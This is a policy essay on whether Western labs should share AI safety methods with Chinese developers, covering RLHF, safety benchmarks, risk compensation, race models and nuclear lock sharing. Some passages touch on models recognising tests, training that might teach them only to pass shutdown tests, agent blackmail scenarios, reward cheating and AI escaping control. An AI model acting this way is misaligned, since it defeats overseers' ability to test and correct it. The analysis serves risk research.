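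An experiment at Anthropic shows that what a reward model learns depends heavily on its labels. Bai, Jones and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Some workers asked for help with everyday tasks and chose the more helpful answer. Others tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and marked the more harmful answer. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, even though the training method was the same. Training on a mixture of the two solved most of the problem.

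### What the 2022 experiments found

OpenAI called its tuned models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time.

The small model was better than the large one at doing what people asked, though it didn't know more, and on the prompts OpenAI's customers were sending, that mattered more than size. Ouyang and colleagues had also told the contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, so this early success of an alignment technique was largely a gain in usefulness. Some of the gains are hard to classify as either safety or capability. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3,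 and a model that makes things up less often is both safer and more useful.

Tuning also made InstructGPT worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and at translating from French, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in during the last step of tuning.

At Anthropic, the effect of RLHF on capabilities depended on the size of the model. Small models got worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on questions without worked examples and equally well on questions with them, which Bai and colleagues called an alignment bonus. Worked examples show even an untuned model what kind of answer to give, so the tuned models had probably learned to recognise what kind of answer was needed, and had gained little new knowledge. RLHF on ordinary conversations also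 raised the scores of models already trained on Python code on a coding test.

The leading Chinese models have far more than 52 billion parameters. If the pattern Anthropic found still holds, preference fine-tuning reduces these models' capabilities little, if at all, which weakens one excuse for skipping it.

### Post-training since 2022

Developers now do far more to a model in post-training, the stage after its initial training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the subject, divides this work into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good examples. In preference tuning, a trained judge model scores its answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a computer program checks them. In an example from RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20 and receives a reward of 1 if it answers 77.

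*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how quickly the usual post-training recipe has changed. In 2022 and 2023 it was the InstructGPT procedure. By 2024, open developers were using direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on comparisons between responses, without a separate reward model, followed by training on verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems the central step in 2025. In 2026, some developers began training many specialist models and merging them into one.

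Chinese labs are among the leaders in this work. According to Lambert, Zhipu's GLM-5 was trained first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agent tasks, and finally on general behaviour. Lambert also writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models still use a great deal of preference tuning.

A Western lab that explained basic RLHF to Moonshot or DeepSeek today would add almost nothing to their models' abilities, because both already use it and much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from verifiable rewards. Sharing an improvement to the training algorithm could add more. *Lecture 5* points out that preference tuning and verifiable rewards use the same algorithms and differ only in where the reward comes from. A lab that found a cheaper or more stable way to train refusals would therefore probably have found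 a better way to train mathematics too. Methods developed for mathematics can also be used for safety. According to Latent Space's *State of Post-Training*, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm behind R1's harmlessness training, came out of DeepSeek's work on mathematics.

### The dispute over RLHF research

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, some people who worry about AI risk concluded that alignment researchers had helped start a race. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended the research in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

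He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have put the basic solutions into practice. Several more ambitious proposals use the same ingredients, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He also thought RLHF had mattered little commercially so far, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it was worth money, he thought, and holding it back would only have led people to underestimate their models for longer, followed by a more abrupt jump. He guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

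Critics replied in the comments that ChatGPT was the obvious counterexample. One of them thought that RLHF was almost the only thing separating ChatGPT from GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He later pointed to Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as an "economically unviable" product that appeared to come from a model trained by imitation without RLHF. Christiano thought it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with its users and had released it in a way that let many more people try it, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good the underlying models had become.

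Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they compared numbers. The critic put total investment in AI for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was willing to accept that figure, and estimated that the whole ChatGPT release had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) by one to four weeks. The critic still thought the effect was larger, because more of the new money would go directly towards general intelligence.

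The critics, who say RLHF mattered commercially, have the better case. Sydney is poor evidence for this because the account of its training was an outsider's guess. InstructGPT is better evidence because OpenAI's contractors preferred the RLHF models to models trained by imitation alone. Christiano's broader argument seems right for most safety research. Few people work on safety, and they aren't trying to speed up capabilities, so their accidental contribution should be small on average. But that average doesn't much help a lab decide whether to share a particular method, because that method could turn out to matter as much as RLHF did.

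The two sides were also arguing about the speed of the whole field, while a government that wants to stay ahead of China cares about the size of its lead. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish research that advances the global frontier from research that helps a rival catch up. If every lab adopts a method on the same day, AI progress speeds up, but the American lead may not change.

### Do safety scores simply follow capability?

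In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far common measures of safety overlap with general ability. They used principal component analysis to find the single scale that best captured the differences between 26 chat models' scores on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. This scale accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in scores, and each model's position on it became its capability score. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation, and −1 means reversed rankings.

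For comparison, math scores on the two main American college entrance exams correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low. In the table, a higher test score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models were less safe.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
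| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

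(GPQA looks out of place in the table, but researchers use it to study how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do.)

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety tests they examined mostly measured capability. They call it safetywashing when ordinary capability gains are presented as safety progress. How a test is scored can matter as much as what it covers. For example, they used two formulas to score how well models' stated confidence matched their accuracy. The Brier score, which also rewards correct answers, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

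These figures compare finished models, so they don't show the effect of any one training method. A developer could train a model on moral questions and raise its ETHICS score without improving it at anything else. The figures are still a useful guide to which methods are worth sharing. If more capable models avoid misconceptions anyway, Chinese developers will get that benefit from their next model without foreign help. Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't improve automatically with capability, so developers have to work on it, and they can do so without necessarily making the model more capable. Knowledge useful for weapons grows as models improve, and a method for removing it removes some of the model's abilities.

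Later studies mostly agree, with some corrections. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results of 53 models on 56 tests of capability and safety. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests with the same label. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024. The result for bias seems to contradict Ren and colleagues, who found that most of their bias tests had little to do with capability, but the result depends heavily on the test. One popular bias score follows reasoning ability, because a model that reasons badly picks the same wrong answers as a prejudiced one.

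Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were an exception, because their scores had little correlation with capability. Models that refused more harmful requests also strongly tended to refuse more innocent ones. A method that made models better at refusing harmful requests while reducing needless refusals would help a Chinese developer sell its model, since customers dislike needless refusals. It would do so even if it didn't help the model write a better exploit.

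For agents the link looks weaker still. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the general knowledge of about 20 models from 2024 and 2025 and compared their scores with their behaviour. Knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional office scenarios, and almost none with resistance to jailbreaks. When the researchers roughly doubled the number of models, the correlation changed to −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.34 for resisting jailbreaks, so the exact values should be treated with caution. Models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company had made them, which suggests that developers' choices matter. *PropensityBench* (2025), another study of agents, reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and general quality.

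### Tests that become training tasks

A dangerous-capability test can make a model more dangerous if a developer trains on it. RAND gives the example of an offensive hacking evaluation, which a lab could use to teach a model the skills it measures.

The growth of verifiable rewards has made it easier to turn safety evaluations into training material. To train a model this way, a developer needs a supply of tasks and a program that checks whether the model has succeeded. A good hacking evaluation contains both: a simulated network with a weakness in it, and a script that detects whether the model broke in. The developer can run the model on the task thousands of times and reward the successes. The script needn't be very accurate. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that training tolerates mistaken rewards, although it studied tasks graded against written criteria, not hacking.

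How much a rival can learn from a test depends on the test's form. A rival learns almost nothing about how to train a model from a published score. A model trained on multiple-choice questions about viruses can learn the answers but not much laboratory skill. A trial with human volunteers makes a poor training task because each attempt takes people hours or days, so a lab could describe how to run one without giving away a ready-made way to train models. Elicitation methods are harder to share safely because they can improve a model's performance even without retraining.

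The repairs CMLKevin and Sun propose for training tasks would make models more capable more directly, because a model that can no longer cheat has to learn the actual skill to earn its reward. That improvement would give a lab good commercial reasons to accept the help, but it is also why someone worried about Chinese capabilities might object.

### Interpretability and cheaper models

Interpretability research can improve capabilities by accident. RAND reports that, in a few cases, discoveries about how models work internally have inspired more efficient designs. The new models were no safer, but they needed less hardware, which is especially useful to Chinese developers under American chip controls.

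Induction heads are probably the clearest case. Researchers at Anthropic described these small circuits in 2022. When a word reappears in a text, the circuit finds the earlier occurrence and copies what came after it. Standard language models do this by comparing every word with all the words before it, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Some designs need less computation because they keep a running summary of the text instead, but early versions were bad at this kind of recall. Researchers at Stanford used this recall as a test while designing H3, a running-summary model that came close to the standard design's performance.

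Nobody at Anthropic could have known beforehand that this finding would be useful for efficiency. Most interpretability results haven't been, so the expected efficiency gain from sharing any one of them is small, but a lab can't rule out a large gain.

### From large to negligible

Nobody has used a single scale to measure how much each of these methods affects capabilities, so the order below is a judgment based on the evidence above. It assumes the recipient doesn't already have the method.

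| Method | Capability externality | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and better training algorithms | Large | The same steps train reasoning, coding and refusals |
| Repairing training tasks that allow cheating | Large | The model has to learn the real skill |
| Automatically graded tests of dangerous abilities, and ways of drawing out full ability | Large in the area tested | A developer can train on the tasks |
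| Interpretability | Usually small, occasionally large | Some findings lead to cheaper designs |
| Monitoring | Small | The model stays the same, though a good monitor could also serve as a judge in training |
| General testing software | Small | Similar tools are widely available |
| Examples for training refusals and resisting jailbreaks | Close to none | Scores on these tests vary largely independently of capability |
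| Filtering dangerous material out of training data | None, or a slight loss | The model learns less |
| Ways to verify claims about a model, reporting of incidents, and written safety frameworks | Negligible | They leave the model's training alone |

The evidence for the rows at the bottom of the table is fairly direct. Ouyang and colleagues mention an experiment in which filtering out harmful documents made a model's text less harmful and its predictions slightly worse. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a method for proving how much computing power a training run used would do little to make models more capable. They make an exception for mathematical checks of a model's behaviour, which might reveal properties that its developers didn't know about.

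A method's place in the order can change as training changes. In 2022, a lab that shared an automatically graded hacking test would mostly have been sharing a way to measure models. Now that developers routinely train on tasks a program can check, the same test could help a rival train a model to hack better.

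## Does making a rival's AI safer lower the total risk?

A safety method could add nothing to a Chinese model's abilities and still fail to make anyone safer, because people may respond to a safer model by using it more recklessly. The case for sharing rests on four premises:

1. A serious AI failure in China would harm people in other countries.
2. Chinese developers would adopt the technique.
3. Adopting it would make a failure less likely.
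4. No side effect would cancel the gain.

Whether Chinese developers would adopt a technique depends largely on their incentives, which vary by lab. The other premises can be false even for a lab that is eager for help.

### Would a failure in China cross borders?

Some failures of Chinese AI would mostly hurt Chinese people. A faulty diagnostic system in a Chengdu hospital would endanger the hospital's patients and hardly anyone else. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives a similar example from the Second World War, when the US military changed its aircraft so quickly that accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

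Other failures would spread through trade and shared software. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, repeat two academics' warning that a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing would affect the world about as much as COVID did. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that even if the United States doesn't trust China, it has an interest in containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through third countries and supply chains.

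People in any country can misuse a Chinese open-weight model. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. An AI system that escaped human control and copied itself across the internet would also threaten every country. So the first premise holds for the failures that people worry about most, though nobody knows how likely those failures are.

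### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that over the next several years Western AI development has a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and Chinese development has a 10 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.96 × 0.90, or 86.4 percent, so the total risk is 13.6 percent. If a Western lab then shares a technique that cuts the Chinese risk by 30 percent, from 10 to 7 percent, the total falls to about 10.7 percent.

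Now suppose that Chinese companies and agencies trust the safer models more and put them into 50 percent more dangerous settings, such as power grids and drone fleets. If the risk grows in proportion, it rises from 7 to 10.5 percent and the total rises to about 14.1 percent, which is higher than before the models were made safer. The total returns to its original level if the number of dangerous settings grows by about 43 percent, because 1/0.7 is about 1.43.

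Increased use cancels the benefit of a weak technique much more easily than that of a strong one. If a technique cuts the risk of each use by 10 percent, 11 percent more use cancels the gain. If it cuts the risk by half, use has to double, and if it cuts the risk by 90 percent, use has to grow tenfold. Health economists use the same arithmetic. *Economic evaluation of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis among men-who-have-sex-with-men in England in 2016* assumed that a preventive drug was 64 percent effective and that people taking it would have 20 percent more exposure to HIV. Their risk would still fall to 43.2 percent of its original level (0.36 × 1.2). Exposure would have to nearly triple to cancel the drug's benefit.

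The gain could also disappear if sharing helped Chinese developers catch up and Western labs cut corners to stay ahead. Western risk would have to rise from 4 to about 7.1 percent to bring the total back to 13.6 percent. Sharing a method of filtering training data seems unlikely to cause an increase of more than three quarters. It is easier to imagine a much better training algorithm, or many techniques shared together, having that effect.

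### How much people compensate for safety

Risk compensation means taking more risks because a safety measure makes each one less dangerous. The best-known study of it, Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), examined the first American rules that required seat belts and other safety devices in cars. It concluded that drivers had responded by taking more risks. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) summarised the claim as saying that extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars offset the lives saved inside them.

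Later studies mostly found a smaller effect than Peltzman did. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the direct benefit of the safety devices was much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offset.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, tested whether seat belts make drivers careless. If they do, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should die as more drivers buckle up, since drivers' belts don't protect them. Cohen and Einav compared American states from 1983 to 1997 and found no significant increase in these deaths, while deaths inside cars fell. Some earlier studies had found that belts led to careless driving, which they explained by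 the fact that people are more likely to wear belts where driving is dangerous. This makes the belts look responsible for the danger.

Peltzman later told Chicago Booth Review that his study was "a primitive piece of work" (*Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*). He still defends the theory and says his critics dispute only the size of the effect.

Evidence from medicine is similar. According to King's College London's *Existing evidence suggests face coverings do not lead to false sense of security*, systematic reviews don't support the fear that HIV prevention drugs or vaccination against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus, lead to more unprotected sex, and for the vaccine they found the opposite. But people do sometimes compensate by taking more risks. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data to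 find that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more. It was unclear whether infections rose or fell overall.

These studies suggest that compensation usually cancels part of a safety gain but rarely all of it. It could cancel more in AI development than in driving. A careless driver is likely to be hurt in a crash, but a developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe. Developers are also competing, and *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports especially strong evidence of large compensation in NASCAR motor racing, where driving slightly faster can win the race.

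The essay suggests that RLHF may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because nobody has measured risk compensation in AI.

### How safety work can backfire without a rival

*Notes on risk compensation* includes a simple model in which safety work makes disaster more likely, even though the lab is rational and has no competitors. The lab chooses how capable a system to deploy, *C*, after seeing how much safety work others have done, *S*. The chance of survival, e^(−*C*/*S*), falls with capability and rises with safety work. If everyone survives, the lab gets a benefit of *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better life without the system is than a catastrophe. The lab does best on average when it sets *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if that is negative.

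Let *k* be 1. When *S* is 1, the lab deploys nothing and everyone survives. When *S* is 2, it sets *C* at 1, and the chance of survival is 61 percent. When *S* is 4, it sets *C* at 3, and the chance of survival falls to 47 percent. The lab's choice is rational because it gets much more benefit in return for the extra risk.

This result depends on the lab always having something more powerful to deploy. If *C* can't go above 3, then doubling *S* again to 8 raises survival to 69 percent, because the lab can't offset the extra safety by deploying something more powerful. Aircraft seem to have followed this pattern. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes in total. Once flying had become common, further safety work made each flight much safer without making pilots reckless.

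So compensation depends on how much a developer is holding back. One reader objected that AI developers are holding back very little, in which case safety work is simply good. The essay's author mostly agreed about the present but thought this could well change as systems become more powerful and dangerous.

The objection applies well to Chinese labs today. Many of them publish no safety results, so fear of a catastrophe probably isn't slowing them much, and sharing a technique would do little to make them less cautious. Moonshot is a partial exception because it removed hacking material from the training of K3.1 Pro. It might have left the material in if it had safeguards it trusted more.

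### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, ranging from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

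Suppose there are two teams and μ is 1. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(2*e*), capped at 1, where *e* is the level of enmity. At full enmity (*e* = 1), the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. At half the enmity, both teams choose the maximum safety level and the chance of disaster is zero. If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, also capped at 1. The chance of disaster is then 67 percent at full enmity and 42 percent at half.

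This model bears on sharing only indirectly, because each team chooses its own level of safety and cannot give another team a better method. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to build trust, and lower enmity never raises the risk in their model. But a technique that also makes the runner-up more capable shrinks the leader's lead. At an enmity (*e*) of 0.5, a leader whose lead falls from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts its safety level from 0.8 to 0.4. Technical exchanges may also reveal how capable each side is, and the teams in the model are always safest when they know nothing about capability.

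*Safety Not Guaranteed* directly addresses better safety knowledge. It models two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage from a dangerous technology. In each round, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win and the most likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A weaker version is safer if the state has learned enough to build something better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1. A state that learns enough before the race ends can use the technology without risk.

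In one of the paper's examples, enmity is low (*e* = 0.3) and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time it is deployed, both states can hold back. They wait while one of them leads, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. With the example's other settings, a safety improvement that cuts the powerful version's risk from 21 to 16 percent raises the chance that the whole race ends in disaster from about 4 percent to about 17 percent. Further improvements lower the total risk again, because the states are already taking the most dangerous option.

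Stafford and colleagues conclude that sharing small safety insights "could backfire" in some situations, and that it may sometimes be better to wait to share a method until it reduces the risk substantially. Another option is to make a weaker version of the technology safer, so that states choose it over the powerful one.

Hostility between states never reduces the total risk, but it does make improving a rival's AI safety more likely to help, because very hostile states will deploy their most powerful technology anyway. This objection to sharing is therefore weaker if relations between Washington and Beijing are as bad as many opponents of sharing believe.

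Helping the laggard catch up can also reduce the risk in this model. When enmity is high, a laggard with a reasonable chance of winning may gamble on technology it doesn't understand, and it becomes more careful once it has caught up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a two-player game, supports the claim about gambling. In *Racing to the Precipice*, however, a close rival makes the leader careless. The models don't settle whether a narrower gap between American and Chinese labs would be safer.

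Robert Trager and four co-authors built a related model of companies that trade safety against performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes what happens when every company learns a new safety method. Each can keep its performance and be safer, or accept more risk to try to beat its rivals. Competition can cancel the whole safety gain. But if companies are already near the highest performance they can afford, they can't trade the extra safety for more performance, so the method lowers the risk.

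Modeling Cooperation adds that sharing could raise the total risk only under restrictive assumptions, and calls such an increase highly unlikely in practice. The danger looks greater in *Safety Not Guaranteed* partly because its states have only a few options, so a small improvement can make them jump from a cautious option to a reckless one. Real developers can adjust more gradually. A modest technique seems more likely to achieve less than its inventors hoped than to make matters worse.

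### Would better safety speed up the race?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how fast two firms choose to advance their AI while a safety threshold rises at a steady speed. Both firms risk a disaster whenever the leader is above the threshold. They can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety does. Faster safety progress favours pacing, because a firm that keeps to the threshold can still grow quickly. However, lowering the risk of disaster above the threshold favours racing. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

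Sharing a technique could lower or raise the total risk. A technique that more quickly raises the level of capability developers can build safely means they give up less by holding back, but one that only makes a reckless project somewhat less likely to end in disaster makes recklessness more attractive. In the model, developers might still race even if safety progresses very quickly.

The pace of development may matter more than any technique. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs during the period when AI takes over AI research. He assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if they race, a figure taken from another group's scenario. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance would fall to 53.6 percent. A common limit on the share of computing power used for capability research would lower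 it to 4.1 percent. The exact numbers mean little, but sharing a technique would not change the labs' reasons to hurry.

Sharing could reduce the pressure to rush if it came with conditions. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous work. Regular payments would work less well, because the laggard would fall further behind until it was no longer a threat, and the leader would then stop paying. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a reason to keep its word. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

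### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

In an accident, an AI system fails at its task or does unintended harm. For example, a military system might misread intelligence and report that an attack is coming. Sharing methods that make models more reliable should help prevent accidents, but this is also where risk compensation is most likely. Hospitals, power companies and armed forces limit their use of AI partly because it is unreliable. RAND warns that they would give a more trustworthy model more dangerous work, including military work in which a remaining error could start a crisis. American officials had a similar worry about giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons. A 43 percent increase in exposure is plausible for a technology that these organisations have only begun to use.

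Misuse is different because a terrorist doesn't become more reckless when a model gets better at refusing. Any risk compensation would come from the developer, who may feel safe releasing a more capable model. If that model has open weights, the release would increase the risk of misuse, because users can remove the refusals. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a better method to share, since removing refusals doesn't restore the missing knowledge. Neither method protects against misuse by the developer or its government, and a model that follows instructions more faithfully would also be more useful to them.

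Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The harm would almost certainly cross borders, and developers are doing little to slow down because of this risk, so sharing a technique wouldn't erode much restraint. The third premise is the weak point, because nobody knows whether today's techniques would work on much more capable systems. DeepSeek's V4 Pro often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. Training such a model until it passes its shutdown tests might make it safer, or might only teach it to behave well in tests. A developer who couldn't tell the difference might give it more freedom.

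Tests that reveal danger are less likely to encourage developers to take more risks. Another point in the discussion of *Notes on risk compensation* was that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer will press ahead. A lab in Beijing that learned how to detect a model faking good behaviour might find that its own model was doing it, which would give the lab a reason to delay the release.

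## What nuclear safety exchanges with Moscow and Beijing showed

Advocates of sharing safety methods with China often ask for a "permissive action link for AI". A permissive action link, or PAL, keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The soldiers guarding the weapon receive the code only with an order from the top of the chain of command, so a thief or a rebellious officer couldn't set it off. Later PALs take longer codes and disable the weapon after several wrong guesses.

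The United States began fitting permissive action links (PALs), which are coded locks, to its nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. It started with weapons kept in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft guarded by only a few Americans. It wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too, because a missile launched by a Soviet officer without orders would kill as many Americans as one Moscow had ordered, and Washington might well have retaliated before learning which it was.

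The early locks were simple devices that engineers could add to an existing weapon. Later ones sit deep inside the warhead, so anyone trying to bypass the lock has to take the weapon apart. An engineer helping another country install one of these has to know a good deal about how that country's warheads work.

### Ding's four cases

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared four decisions and used this difference to explain why Washington shared its locks with some countries and not others.

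| Country | Years | Type of lock | Earlier technical contact | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Limited | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Some, under tight restrictions | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Little | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Shared |

The Kennedy administration could share a basic lock for nuclear weapons by describing it, because a competent weapons engineer who heard the idea could work out the rest. The Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, talked about the devices in a public speech in December 1962.

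Ding argues that sharing a complex lock takes tacit knowledge as well as a description. Passing on that knowledge requires trust, because each side could learn things about the other's weapons that it isn't supposed to know. Ding thinks this trust comes from regular technical contact over many years. American and Russian weapons scientists had that contact before they began cooperating on complex locks. They measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988 and were visiting each other's laboratories by 1992.

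With Pakistan, Washington had little to build on. Lewis (2007), an arms control scholar, recalls that after the 1999 coup a friend argued in a newspaper article that Washington should declassify basic information about permissive action links (PALs), which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use. Washington still withheld the information. According to RAND, American policymakers feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Pakistan was widely believed to store its warheads apart from its missiles. If its generals trusted the locks, they might keep complete weapons in the field, where troops could fire them sooner in a crisis with India and thieves could reach them more easily.

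The United States helped Pakistan in other ways. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* (Lewis, 2010) judged that substantial American assistance had left the arsenal largely secure in peacetime. So refusing to share the most sensitive device didn't rule out useful help. The limit to peacetime is important, though, because the officials' worry about readiness was mostly about what would happen in a crisis.

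Four cases are too few to separate the effect of technical contact from everything else that differed between these countries. Russia in 1994 had a huge arsenal, unpaid guards and a collapsing economy, which gave Washington an urgent reason to help that it didn't have in China. American scientists also had less to give away in Russia than in China, because the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States and about 45 by China.

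### China asks for locks

According to Ding, Chinese weapons scientists asked for help with PALs after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, when political turmoil had made control of the arsenal a more pressing worry. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, describes an earlier request in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). He writes that Harold Agnew, one of his predecessors, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen in the early 1980s and brought home a request for PAL technology. The Department of Energy, which runs the American laboratories, refused on the grounds that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

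The legal argument against sharing with China looks weak. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to get them, but it counts any country that tested a bomb before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, and China first tested one in 1964. The argument is stronger against sharing with Pakistan, which first tested in 1998.

American weapons specialists made nine trips to China during the 1990s, by Ding's count. Not all of the visitors were there to talk about safety. Hecker says only two of the five Americans who went to Lop Nur in June 1990 were full-fledged weapons scientists, and the other three worked with foreign intelligence. The Chinese knew this and showed them around anyway. One of the three was Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos intelligence officer who kept going back. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he learned more about China's nuclear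 weapons infrastructure than any other American.

In February 1994 a Chinese delegation toured the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. That October Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, in Sichuan, the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. His team had already concluded that the Chinese built their weapons to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. Apparently the warheads weren't designed to prevent a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive inside went off by accident. His hosts were particularly interested in working together on weapons safety, which he recommended to Washington as one of four areas to start with.

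Neither side found permissive action links (PALs) easy to discuss. Ding reports confusion about what the term meant. People use it for a coded switch and also for a whole system of codes, procedures and warhead design, and helping with the whole system is a far bigger step. Both sides also feared exposing their weaknesses. A Chinese engineer who explained the problem well enough to get good advice would have shown the Americans where China's weapons were vulnerable, and an American who explained a modern lock in detail might have helped someone defeat it.

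They had reason to be wary. China tested a warhead at Lop Nur the week Hecker was in Mianyang, and he didn't know about it. Hui Zhang of Harvard, whose research Hecker now cites, found that the test demonstrated principles for a more advanced generation of warheads. Hecker's hosts had told him they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. This was partly true, since a test in 1996 used explosives that are much harder to set off by accident, but the same series of tests also gave China smaller and lighter warheads.

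### The laboratory exchange and the Cox report

In July 1994 the State Department approved an exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories, but limited it at first to arms control and non-proliferation, leaving weapons safety for later. Officials from six American agencies supervised the work. Hecker blames a stifling bureaucracy and says most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to Pakistan's and North Korea's missile and nuclear programmes.

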